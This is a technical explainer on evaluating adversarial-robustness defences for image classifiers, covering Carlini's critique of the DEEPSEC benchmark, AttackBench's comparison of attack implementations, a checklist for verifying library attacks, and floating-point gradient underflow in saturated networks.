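In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) called DEEPSEC's goals laudable but its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". Carlini also presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared.

### Attacks replayed from an undefended network

The instructions in DEEPSEC's code repository describe four steps. The user first trains undefended networks and picks the images to attack, then runs the attacks on the undefended networks and saves the perturbed images, then trains the defended networks, and finally feeds them the saved images. No attack computes a gradient through a defended network, so every test is a transfer attack with the undefended network as the substitute.

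In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, a complaint on the project's GitHub page, Carlini (2019) compared this to inventing a computer that stores the bytes of each number in a new order. Existing malware would not run on it, but the computer would be no more secure, because the new order only breaks programs written for other machines.

The DEEPSEC team replied that their paper had stated this limit at the start of its second section. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the original network but is unaware of any defence, and called this scenario "non-adaptive and white-box". They also argued that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one.

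This second argument is good, and the maintainers of RobustBench make a similar point. However, it does not justify replaying old images, because there is an option in between.

| Test | Network the attack is run on | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, as in DEEPSEC | Undefended original | These particular images do not transfer |
| Fixed attack, as in RobustBench | Defended network | A standard attack fails |
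| Adaptive attack | Defended network, with changes made for that defence | An attack designed for this defence fails |

Carlini accepts that a white-box test may use unmodified attacks, but says the tester must still run them on each defence. The DEEPSEC team replied that their code could attack most of the defended networks if the user replaced the original model file with the defended one, which suggests that they could have done this. It would not have been a complete solution, because Carlini notes that many of the defences are non-differentiable or mask gradients, so a proper test would have needed extensive work on each.

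The difference matters a great deal for defences of that period. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Using attacks adapted to the masking, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the threat models the defences' designers had chosen. Carlini says that most of the defences in DEEPSEC have 0% robustness against the best known attacks.

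The paper stated this limit once, but readers still missed it. Carlini reports that before the paper's own conference took place, a speaker at another security conference had quoted it as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting. As an easy correction, Carlini asked the authors to add "transfer-only" to the abstract and to each general conclusion.

### Averages that hide the worst attack

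Ling and colleagues gave each defence an average accuracy over all the attacks instead of applying the worst-case rule. The two measures can rank defences in opposite orders, as in this invented example with ten images and four attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Defence B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |

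The first three attacks fool defence A on image 1 only, while attack 4 fools it on images 1 to 9. The first three attacks fool defence B on images 1 to 4, and attack 4 fools it on images 1 to 5. Defence A has the higher average accuracy, but anyone who knows about attack 4 can defeat it on nine of the ten images.

The average also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. If the testers leave out attacks 2 and 3, the averages become 50% for defence A and 55% for defence B, which reverses the ranking. The worst-case figures stay at 10% for A and 50% for B.

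In DEEPSEC, NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, had the highest average score on CIFAR-10. Carlini points out that when attacks were run directly on the defences, NAT had already proved less accurate than PGD adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, under every norm tested. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* warns that weak adversarial training can give almost perfect protection against the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), because the network learns to change where its gradient points. Replayed images cannot reveal this weakness, because the attack that produced them never uses the defended network's gradient.

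DEEPSEC's averages also combine different threat models. Carlini explains that 60% robustness would then mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random, with a 50% chance of ℓ∞, 5% of ℓ0 and 45% of ℓ2, and then picks a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. His weights are slightly off. The table has 11 rows for ℓ∞, one for ℓ0 and seven for ℓ2, or about 58%, 5% and 37%. The objection holds for any weights, because no attacker would choose a norm or an attack this way.

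Some of the attacks in the average have no perturbation budget and, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. An early draft by Carlini argues that such an attack should eventually succeed on every image, if only by turning it into a real picture of another class. The attack's success rate is therefore uninformative, and evaluations should report the size of the change instead.

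The choice of measure also affects how to read the finding about combined defences. Ling and colleagues treated the lack of overall improvement as the main result and the higher lower bound as a smaller benefit, but the lower bound matters more for security. If the same pattern had appeared in attacks run directly on the defended networks, it would have been a reason to combine defences.

### Budgets and threat models

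A perturbation budget should be small enough that the image's true label cannot change. For CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Carlini says people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of size 0.1. In some tests, Ling and colleagues used budgets of up to 0.5 and 0.6.

A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey. With a budget of 0.6, a black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white one can fall to 0.4, so every pixel can take any value between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can therefore replace the picture with a low-contrast version of any other picture, and a classifier that labels the new picture correctly would count as having failed.

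Large budgets can still be useful as points on a security evaluation curve, but they are a poor basis for a single score.

Carlini also found a table in which an attacker on MNIST was less likely to succeed with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. This should be impossible, because a real attacker could use only part of the larger budget. In the draft, Carlini attributes the result to the choice of FGSM, which moves each pixel by the full ε in one step without testing smaller changes.

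Ling and colleagues also tested defences outside their stated threat models. Mądry and colleagues designed PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.031, but the DEEPSEC tests also included ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks. Such tests can be informative, as Talluri's results with several norms showed, but a low score in another norm does not refute the designers' claim. Carlini asks testers to say explicitly when they depart from the original threat model.

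Attacks also have threat models. Each attack in DEEPSEC keeps the change small in one norm, but Ling and colleagues measured the size of the changes in all the norms. An ℓ∞ attack may move every pixel by ε because changing more pixels by that amount doesn't increase the ℓ∞ norm. The resulting ℓ2 norm is large, but it is little guide to how small a change an ℓ2 attack would need.

A different problem affected the tests of detectors, which are defences meant to flag adversarial inputs rather than classify them correctly. A detector has a threshold, and a stricter setting catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary images. Ling and colleagues adjusted the settings for each attack to equalise the false alarm rates. Carlini objects that a real defender must choose a setting before knowing which attack will come. Even after the adjustment, the rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. A detector with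 six times as many false alarms may catch more attacks simply because it flags more images overall. A fair protocol would set each detector's threshold once, at a shared false alarm rate, and keep it for every attack.

### Success rates with different denominators

The least-likely-class attack (LLC) takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Its iterative version, ILLC, takes many smaller steps and is much stronger. In DEEPSEC's table for CIFAR-10, however, LLC seems to be the stronger attack. Carlini notes that the networks' average accuracy was 39.4% under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC, and that accuracy was lower under LLC for every network but one.

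The explanation is that Ling and colleagues replayed only the images that had already fooled the undefended network. ILLC had succeeded on all 1,000 images, but LLC had succeeded on only 134. The figures for the network with PGD adversarial training show the effect:

| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked on the undefended network | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes there, replayed on the defended network | 134 | 1,000 |
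| Successes on the defended network | about 52 | 163 |
| Reported success rate | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Known successes as a share of all 1,000 images | 5.2% | 16.3% |

LLC's rate is more than twice as high, but ILLC has three times as many known successes. The 134 images were probably easier targets than the rest, since even a weak attack had worked on them.

Dividing both counts by 1,000 does not fully fix the comparison, because Ling and colleagues did not report how many of the other 866 LLC images fooled the defended network. Some may have, even though they failed on the original network. If 111 of them (about 13%) did, LLC would match ILLC. The table therefore cannot show which attack transfers better. To find out, a tester would have to replay all 1,000 images from each attack on the defended network, or compare both attacks on the same 134 images.

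The tester should also run the defended network on the unaltered images, because any image the network already misclassifies would otherwise count as a success for the attack.

### Mistakes in the rewritten code

Ling and colleagues rewrote the attacks and defences to fit DEEPSEC's common interface. Carlini checked four of the attacks on MNIST and found that all of them were too weak:

| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere | Basis for comparison |
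|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA, γ = 0.1 | 76% | 95% | The official code in CleverHans |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published results |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published results |

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a limited share of the pixels, set by γ. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size.

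The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both programs attacked the same network. The results of DEEPSEC's FGSM varied noticeably from run to run, but not enough to explain so large a gap. The BIM and PGD comparisons rely on results from other work, so differences between the networks could explain part of the gap, although one would expect attacks with such a large budget to succeed 100% of the time against an undefended network.

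Carlini's draft describes how to make this kind of check reliable. DEEPSEC used the neural-network library PyTorch, but CleverHans then supported only TensorFlow, another such library. Carlini copied the trained weights into a TensorFlow network and confirmed that both networks gave the same prediction, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. FGSM from CleverHans then fooled the copy on 61% of the images. The same adversarial images also fooled the original PyTorch network 61% of the time, which ruled out a fault in the copy. Carlini could not explain what was wrong with DEEPSEC's version of FGSM.

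Some settings in the paper also differed from those in the code. For one variant of FGSM, the paper gave an ε of 0.05 and the repository suggested 0.1. The paper did not state the number of iterations for any gradient-based attack. Someone reproducing the results from the paper alone would have had to guess this number, and could have tested different attacks as a result.

PGD adversarial training had three faults, which Carlini (2019), in *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect*, reported to the authors in February 2019:

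- The training loss mixed adversarial examples with ordinary images, while Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples only.
- The network was much smaller than Mądry and colleagues recommended. One of their main findings was that robustness needs more capacity than ordinary accuracy does.
- Training on MNIST lasted 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 83.

Carlini thinks these faults may explain why the simpler form of adversarial training performed better. Unlike the attack errors, they make a defence look weaker than it is.

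The DEEPSEC team admitted that they had "carelessly mixed" unaltered and adversarial images in training and promised a quick fix. They doubted that the mixing mattered, reasoning that an unaltered image is itself within the perturbation budget and is therefore harmless extra training data. Aleksander Mądry, one of the designers of PGD adversarial training, replied in the same discussion that mixing produces less robust networks overall, and pointed to published experiments.

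The authors defended the other two choices by arguing that they had given every defence the same architecture and training length, and that tuning each one separately would make the comparison unfair. They agreed that a second set of experiments with a larger network would be better. Mądry accepted that a fixed architecture and training time could allow a valid comparison if the testers retuned the other settings, but warned against drawing broad conclusions from a setup that might severely weaken one defence.

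Testing every training method on the same network shows which one does best there, which is useful to someone who cannot use a larger network. It does not show how good the published defence is, but readers will think it does if the table uses the defence's name. A protocol could include both this test and a test of the defence as published, under separate labels.

It is unclear whether the promised fix ever reached the code. According to ecosyste.ms, the DEEPSEC repository last changed on 21 May 2019, during the conference, and has 15 open issues. In an undated note in the repository, Ling and colleagues say that they reorganised all the code "for better readability and adaptability", but they do not mention the loss function. Anyone who uses DEEPSEC now should check that function before training a defence with it. The other attacks and defences need checking too, because Carlini did not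 examine the remaining defences and warned against assuming they were correct. Carlini recommends comparing any rewritten attack or defence with an existing implementation, and notes that correct public versions of all five were available at the time.

### What the transfer results still show

Carlini would disregard DEEPSEC's main tables except as evidence about transfer. Of the 1,000 ILLC images that fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network, 837 did not fool the adversarially trained network, even though its training used a faulty version of the method. This result is relevant to an attacker who has a copy of the original network and does not know that its owner has since added a defence.

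The figures do not extend to transfer attacks in general. The defended networks had the same architecture and training settings as the undefended one, which probably made transfer easier than from an unrelated substitute. But an attacker who knew about the defence could train a substitute with the same defence, and might do much better. The faults in the attack code also affect the saved images, so correct versions of the attacks might transfer at different rates.

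Ling and colleagues concluded that ℓ∞ attacks are much more transferable than ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks. Carlini points out that they tested only one ℓ0 attack. The comparison with ℓ2 is also doubtful, because many of the ℓ∞ attacks used the large budgets described above, while several of the ℓ2 attacks searched for the smallest change that would fool the undefended network. An image that only just fools one network may easily fail to fool another, so the ℓ∞ images may have transferred better because the changes were larger.

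## Choosing an implementation of an attack

Most testers take their attacks from a library instead of rewriting them, as DEEPSEC's designers did. However, many library attacks are also rewrites of someone else's code. Two programs called APGD can give different robust accuracies for the same network and images, even if neither has a bug.

### Why programs with the same name differ

Differences in default settings are easy to overlook. By default, AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 steps, but TorchAttacks runs it for only 10. The shorter run also changes how the attack works, because APGD spaces its step-size checks according to the length of the run. In a 100-step run, the first check comes after step 22. In a 10-step run, the TorchAttacks code makes its first check after step 2 and another after every later step. From step 3 onwards, a single step that does not raise the loss is enough to halve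 the step size.

TorchAttacks sets ε to 8/255 by default for both APGD and FAB, whichever norm the user selects. A user who switches from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 without changing ε can make even a weak network look robust, because 8/255 (about 0.031) is a sixteenth of the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

Programs also differ in how many random starting points they try. More starts help an attack that gets stuck, but each run must be shorter if the total computation is fixed. The TorchAttacks version of APGD uses one start and resets the random seed to 0 on every call, so running it twice repeats the same search. To try a different starting point, a user has to change the seed or ask for more restarts.

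Implementations may also differ in their loss. TorchAttacks offers cross-entropy and DLR for APGD and uses cross-entropy by default. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by more than five percentage points in Croce and Hein's comparison, so two testers who both report "APGD" may have run attacks of quite different strength. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* offers PGD implementations from other libraries under a single name, so the user needs to record which one ran.

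Implementations also differ in when they stop. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation can stop as soon as the label flips, or continue and try to shrink the perturbation. Stopping early saves time but tends to leave larger perturbations.

Finally, some programs return the last image they produced instead of the best one. Suppose PGD pushes an image into the wrong class at step 30, but the image is back in the right class by step 100. A program that returns only the final image reports a failure, although it had an adversarial example at step 30. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) set out to remove this problem from its comparison of attacks.

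### How AttackBench measures an attack

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, ranks attacks, whereas RobustBench ranks defended models. AttackBench wraps each network in code that counts the attack's forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. The benchmark allows at most 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient for every image. The attack can keep running without crashing but makes no further progress, so testers can enforce the limit without editing any attack's code.

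The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example that the attack found within the limit, even if the program later discards it. This is fair to the underlying method, but it can overstate the program's performance. An attack that returns its last image may score well in AttackBench but do worse for someone who calls it directly from the library.

For each image, AttackBench records the distance d\* between the original and the closest adversarial example found. As on Dong and colleagues' platform, a minimum-norm attack such as FAB, which looks for the smallest change, runs once per image, while a fixed-budget attack such as PGD runs at several values of ε (ten in AttackBench). For ℓ∞, the testers start at 1/255 and double ε after each failure. If the attack first succeeds at 8/255, its smallest successful ε is probably between 4/255 and 8/255, and they use the remaining six runs to halve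 that interval repeatedly. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each.

The distances then give the security evaluation curve, in which robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose recorded distance is greater than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(d_i^{*} > \varepsilon\big)$$

A stronger attack pulls the curve down faster and leaves a smaller area beneath it. Call this area A, measured from zero up to some maximum budget ε₀. The testers also construct a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. Its area is A\*. Local optimality compares the two on one network:

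$$\text{local optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Here ρ₀ is the network's accuracy before any attack, and ρ₀ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, or 100%. Global optimality is the average over M networks:

$$\text{global optimality} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{local optimality}_m$$

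In an invented example with five images, the network already misclassifies image 5, so its distance is zero. The other distances are in steps of 1/255, and the maximum budget ε₀ is 8.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | no success | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Local optimality | 90% | 85% | 100% |

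The area under each curve equals the average distance, counting each failure as ε₀. For attack A this is (1 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 0)/5 = 2.8. Accuracy before the attack is 80%, so an attack that never succeeded would have an area of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Attack A therefore scores (6.4 − 2.8)/(6.4 − 2.4) = 0.90, and attack B scores (6.4 − 3.0)/(6.4 − 2.4) = 0.85.

The curves cross, and at an ε of 3, robust accuracy is 40% under attack A and 20% under attack B, so B is the better choice at that budget despite its lower optimality. The optimality scores also depend on ε₀. Raising it from 8 to 16 increases A's score to 96% and lowers B's to 79%, because B's one failure then counts twice as much.

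### Which attacks came out best

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations. They used the original code where they could and added versions from six libraries: AdvLib, Foolbox, ART, TorchAttacks, DeepRobust and CleverHans. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks (C1 to C5) and four ImageNet networks, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from ImageNet. They kept each implementation's default settings except the number of steps, which they adjusted to fit the limit.

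The paper gives local optimality for each CIFAR-10 network. Averaging these scores over the five networks gives the following leaders:

| Norm | Highest average | Next attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, original code: 98.4% | FMN, AdvLib: 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, AdvLib: 93.4% | APGD for ℓ1, original code: 91.2% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, Foolbox, and APGD, original code: both 92.9% | Targeted APGD, original code: 92.2% |
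| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, original code: 97.6% | APGD, original code: 97.5% |

σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD and DDN are all minimum-norm attacks. In a later summary of the project, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently do best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some of the benchmark's authors also designed leading attacks, σ-zero and DDN among them, and Rony co-wrote AdvLib. The code and results are public, so outsiders can check the ranking.

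For ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, the choice between the original APGD and AdvLib's version hardly matters, since they average 97.5% and 96.2% respectively. The FMN results are a stronger reason not to trust a library as a whole. Foolbox's version scored the same as the original under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but under ℓ2 it averaged 53.9%, compared with 89.3% for the original. Checking it under ℓ∞ alone would not have revealed the problem.

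The ranking also depends on the target. AdvLib's version of FAB scored 97.4% on C3 under ℓ2 but 1.2% on C4. It found adversarial examples for 98.2% of the C4 images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary.

A quick attack can be useful while code is still changing. On C1 under ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of the TrustRegion attack reached 84.9% with an average of 24 passes per image. The original targeted APGD reached 99.5% but needed 1,366 passes.

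### Two gaps between versions of APGD

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, ART's version of APGD scored about 26%, while the original scored 90.9%. (The 2025 summary credits the higher figure to AdvLib, but AdvLib's per-network scores average 80.8%.) Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. With about 100 gradient steps for each value of ε, five starts would leave only 20 steps each.

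This is a real handicap, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. ART's default number of starts should be just as costly under other norms, yet the gap there is much smaller:

| APGD, average over five CIFAR-10 networks | Original | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 91.2% | 80.8% | 25.4% |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | 90.8% | 71.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 96.2% | 77.5% |

(The ℓ1 averages differ slightly from the figures in the text of the paper, probably because the per-network scores are rounded to whole percentages.)

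On C1, ART's APGD scored 95.8% under ℓ2 with only 297 backward passes, close to the original's 97.9%. Under ℓ1 it scored 12% on the same network with 457 backward passes, so a shortage of steps cannot be the main cause of the low ℓ1 score there.

The ℓ1 step is a more likely cause. As Cinà and colleagues explain, the simplest gradient step under ℓ1 puts the whole change into a single component of the image, which works badly when pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The original code for ℓ1 is a separate attack, published a year after APGD, that spreads each step over many components. If ART uses a more general APGD step instead, its version is a different attack under ℓ1. Running ART's program with one start would help to identify the cause, since a score still near 26% would rule out the restarts.

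The other gap is on ImageNet, where the original APGD scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss, which differs between the two programs. That is plausible, since cross-entropy gradients can become too small for the computer to represent accurately. But the original code did slightly better than AdvLib's on CIFAR-10 under both norms, with the same difference in defaults. Either the loss matters far more on ImageNet or something else also went wrong there, and running both programs with the same loss would show which.

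Testers who use the whole of AutoAttack are less exposed to this problem, because it runs APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR.

### Crashes and attacks that never ran

Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from finishing. Their 2025 summary describes crashes during initialisation, crashes caused by label-indexing errors, and programs that cannot use a different ε for each image in a batch.

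An attack such as BB can fail at initialisation, because it has to start from an image the network already misclassifies before working back towards the original. On C1 under ℓ2, Foolbox's version averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it seems never to have reached its main search.

In the main tests, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2% on C1 and 61% on C2, almost certainly because the networks already misclassified those shares of the images. The program probably crashed right after its first prediction, because TorchAttacks takes a single ε for the whole batch, while AttackBench's search uses a separate ε for each image. With one image per batch, the same program ran normally under ℓ∞ and had a success rate of 98.5%, matching the original implementation.

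An attack that changes nothing should have a local optimality of 0, but AttackBench gives this one between 56% and 71%, depending on the network and norm. The published formula cannot produce these scores, so the scoring code must treat failed images differently. Readers of the tables should look at the success rate and the number of passes before the optimality score, because a program that scores 60% may not have changed any image.

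### What a low score means

A program may score low because its defaults don't suit the limit on passes. For example, ART's version of the attack by Carlini and Wagner scored 68.8% on C5 under ℓ2, and CleverHans' version scored 95.5%. Both used essentially all of their 2,000 passes, but ART's version made about three backward passes for every forward pass and CleverHans' made one. ART's version might catch up if it had more passes, whereas extra passes would be unlikely to fix a bug such as a step in the wrong direction.

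The ten-run search also disadvantages fixed-budget attacks in a way that an ordinary benchmark does not. A tester who wants robust accuracy at 8/255 runs PGD or APGD only at that ε and can use every pass there.

Even a high score is relative to the best result among the attacks tried, so a new attack can lower the scores of the others. In the invented example, suppose attack C finds an adversarial example for image 4 at a distance of 2 and does no better than the others on the remaining images. The reference area falls from 2.4 to 1.6. Attack A's score drops from 90% to 75%, and attack B's from 85% to 71%, although neither program has changed.

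All the attacks in AttackBench rely on gradients, so on a network with gradient masking they could all miss the same nearby adversarial examples and still score close to 100% for optimality. Optimality measures an attack relative to the other attacks tested, so a tester still needs other evidence that those attacks are effective.

The scores also apply to particular versions of the software. The AttackBench site gives the paper's totals of 20 attacks and 102 implementations. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, describes a Python package that the team has released since the paper, which lets users run the comparison themselves. PyPI's *recent updates for attackbenchlib* (2026) lists version 1.0.9 on 10 April 2026. That version marks two library attacks as not yet working, and its list of supported attacks omits σ-zero, the leader under ℓ0. AdvLib also had a new release in June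 2026, so its current code may differ from the code that Cinà and colleagues tested.

### Checking a library attack against the original

A published score is a good reason to try one implementation first. The tester should compare the installed version with the original code, on the network and norm the study will use, before relying on it.

1. **Set every option by hand.** Give both programs the same norm, ε, number of steps, number of starts, step size, loss and stopping rule. Record the library versions. Check that both expect pixel values from 0 to 1 and receive logits, since a loss designed for logits may behave differently on probabilities.
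2. **Compare predictions before attacking.** Use the same weights and images, and confirm that the network gives the same outputs through both programs. If the programs need different neural-network libraries, this step also tests the converted network, as Carlini did with DEEPSEC's.
3. **Compare a single step.** Turn off random starts if possible, or give both programs the same starting image. After one step, the two perturbed images should agree almost exactly. If they do not, the fault is in the loss, the gradient, the step or the projection. Finding it is much easier now than after 100 steps.
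4. **Count the passes.** AdvLib has a function, described in the documentation of the Adversarial Library, that runs an attack and reports its running time and its forward and backward passes. A 100-step run with one start should make roughly 100 of each. One forward pass and no backward passes means that the attack did not run.
5. **Measure the returned images independently.** Feed them back to the network, and compute their distance from the originals in the chosen norm. Do not rely on the program's own success marker. If the program returns its last image, save the best one at each step and see how much the result changes.
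6. **Compare results image by image.** Two programs can have the same robust accuracy but fool different images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, each program fools about 40 that the other misses. They are probably equally strong, and the differences may come from random starts. If the original fools 80 images that the library version misses, and the library version fools only 2 that the original misses, the library version is weaker.
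7. **Change the batch size.** Run some of the images one at a time. Large differences suggest that the program handles batches incorrectly, as with APGD in TorchAttacks.
8. **Double the number of steps.** If a gap between the programs closes, the weaker one probably needed more computation. If it stays, look for a bug or a difference in the method.

The tester should repeat the comparison for every norm in the study, using at least one undefended network and one adversarially trained network. An undefended network is so easy to fool at the usual ε that weak and strong attacks may both reduce its accuracy to zero.

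## Keeping the attack's gradient accurate in floating-point arithmetic

An attack with no coding errors can still fail because its gradient values are too small to store in floating point. This usually happens when the cross-entropy loss is applied to a network that is very confident in its answers. Several replacement losses avoid the problem. Some also strengthen attacks on networks with ordinary confidence, though the reason is less clear.

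### Cross-entropy as a sum over rival classes

Write z_y for the true class's logit. Cross-entropy is then

$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is −∇z_y plus the sum of p_j ∇z_j over all classes. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can rewrite this as a sum over the wrong classes, or rivals:

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla (z_i - z_y)$$

Each rival contributes a direction that raises its own logit relative to the true class's logit. The weight on that direction is the rival's probability. While the classifier is still right, the weight depends only on how far each rival is below the true class:

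$$p_i = \frac{e^{-(z_y - z_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}}$$

The true class's logit exceeds the next-highest logit by the logit gap, Δ, and exceeds the others by at least Δ. The denominator is greater than 1, so every weight is smaller than e^(−Δ), and the whole gradient shrinks exponentially as Δ grows. In exact arithmetic, this would not weaken an ℓ∞ PGD attack, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign.

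### Gaps of 5, 20 and 110 in 32 bits

Suppose a network classifies images as either cats or dogs, and the image shows a cat. Backpropagation starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit, which is p_cat − 1 for the cat logit and p_dog for the dog logit. In exact arithmetic, these two values are equal and opposite.

| Gap Δ | Stored p_cat | Stored p_dog | Gradient for cat logit | Gradient for dog logit |
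|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99331 | 0.00669 | −0.00669 | 0.00669 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 5, both numbers are accurate to several digits.

At a logit gap of 20, the exact probability of "cat" is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. The 32-bit numbers near 1 are too far apart to represent this, so it rounds to 1. The probability of "dog" is tiny, but 32 bits can still store it accurately. The computed gradient therefore keeps the term that raises the dog logit but loses the term that lowers the cat logit.

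Rounding can make an attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose the true class is cat, and brightening one pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 0.5 and the dog logit at a rate of 0.3. The attack should darken the pixel, because brightening it widens the gap between the two logits. But if the cat's probability rounds to 1, the cat's entry in the loss gradient becomes 0. Only the dog's entry remains, so the computed gradient for the pixel is positive and PGD brightens it. In 32-bit arithmetic, this can begin at a gap of about 17. A program can avoid the error by computing the true class's entry as minus the sum of the other classes' probabilities, rather than subtracting 1 from a rounded probability.

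At a gap of 110, the dog's probability should be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. This is smaller than the smallest positive 32-bit float, so it underflows to zero. Both entries of the gradient are now zero, so PGD stops changing the input.

### Where the thresholds come from

Let s be the smallest positive number in a format, which is always a power of two. The rival's weight, e^(−Δ), falls below s when Δ exceeds the threshold λ = −ln s. In 32 bits, the smallest normal number is 2⁻¹²⁶ and the 23 mantissa bits extend the range down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so λ = 149 × ln 2 ≈ 103.28.

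| Format | Smallest positive number | Threshold λ | Threshold if subnormals become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 16.64 | 9.70 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ | 103.28 | 87.34 |
| 64-bit | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ | 744.44 | 708.40 |

Yu and colleagues use the values in the third column. These values are slightly approximate because a computer that rounds to the nearest number turns anything between half of s and s into s. The rival's weight therefore reaches zero at a gap about 0.69 larger than the one listed.

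The last column applies when the software or hardware sets subnormal numbers to zero for speed. This could explain why Mahmood and colleagues found a zero gradient on a ballot image with a gap of only 97.8.

The gradient can underflow even when the gap is below the threshold. Averaging the loss over a batch of 1,000 images divides each image's gradient by 1,000, which lowers the threshold by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Backpropagation then multiplies the gradient by the weights of each earlier layer, which can make it underflow before it reaches the pixels.

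Switching to 64 bits raises the threshold about sevenfold, which is enough for some networks but not all. The gaps reach the thousands on one defence described below.

### Saturated networks and an early repair

An early case came from a 2017 proposal by Nayebi and Ganguli to protect networks by saturating them. A saturated unit operates on the flat part of its activation function, where changing the input barely changes the output. A saturated sigmoid unit, for example, has an output close to 0 or 1.

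Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained small three-layer networks with a penalty that pushed their hidden units into saturation. They then attacked them with the one-step attack FGSM. The defence appeared to work almost perfectly:

| Network | Accuracy before attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
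|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, unsaturated | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, unsaturated | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

(A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than those in the unsaturated network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the remaining 2.1%, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

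Brendel and Bethge fixed this by computing the gradient on a slightly different network. They reduced the gain of the sigmoid units, meaning how steeply the units respond to their input. This barely changed the outputs of the saturated units but made their gradients large enough to compute. They used this gradient to build an adversarial image, which they tested on the original network. In the ReLU network the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the output layer instead.

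They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks, but their results show that the apparent robustness of their own networks was a numerical artefact. The results also show that the losses discussed next, which rescale or replace the softmax at the end of the network, would address the ReLU network's problem but not zeros that arise inside the hidden layers of a sigmoid network.

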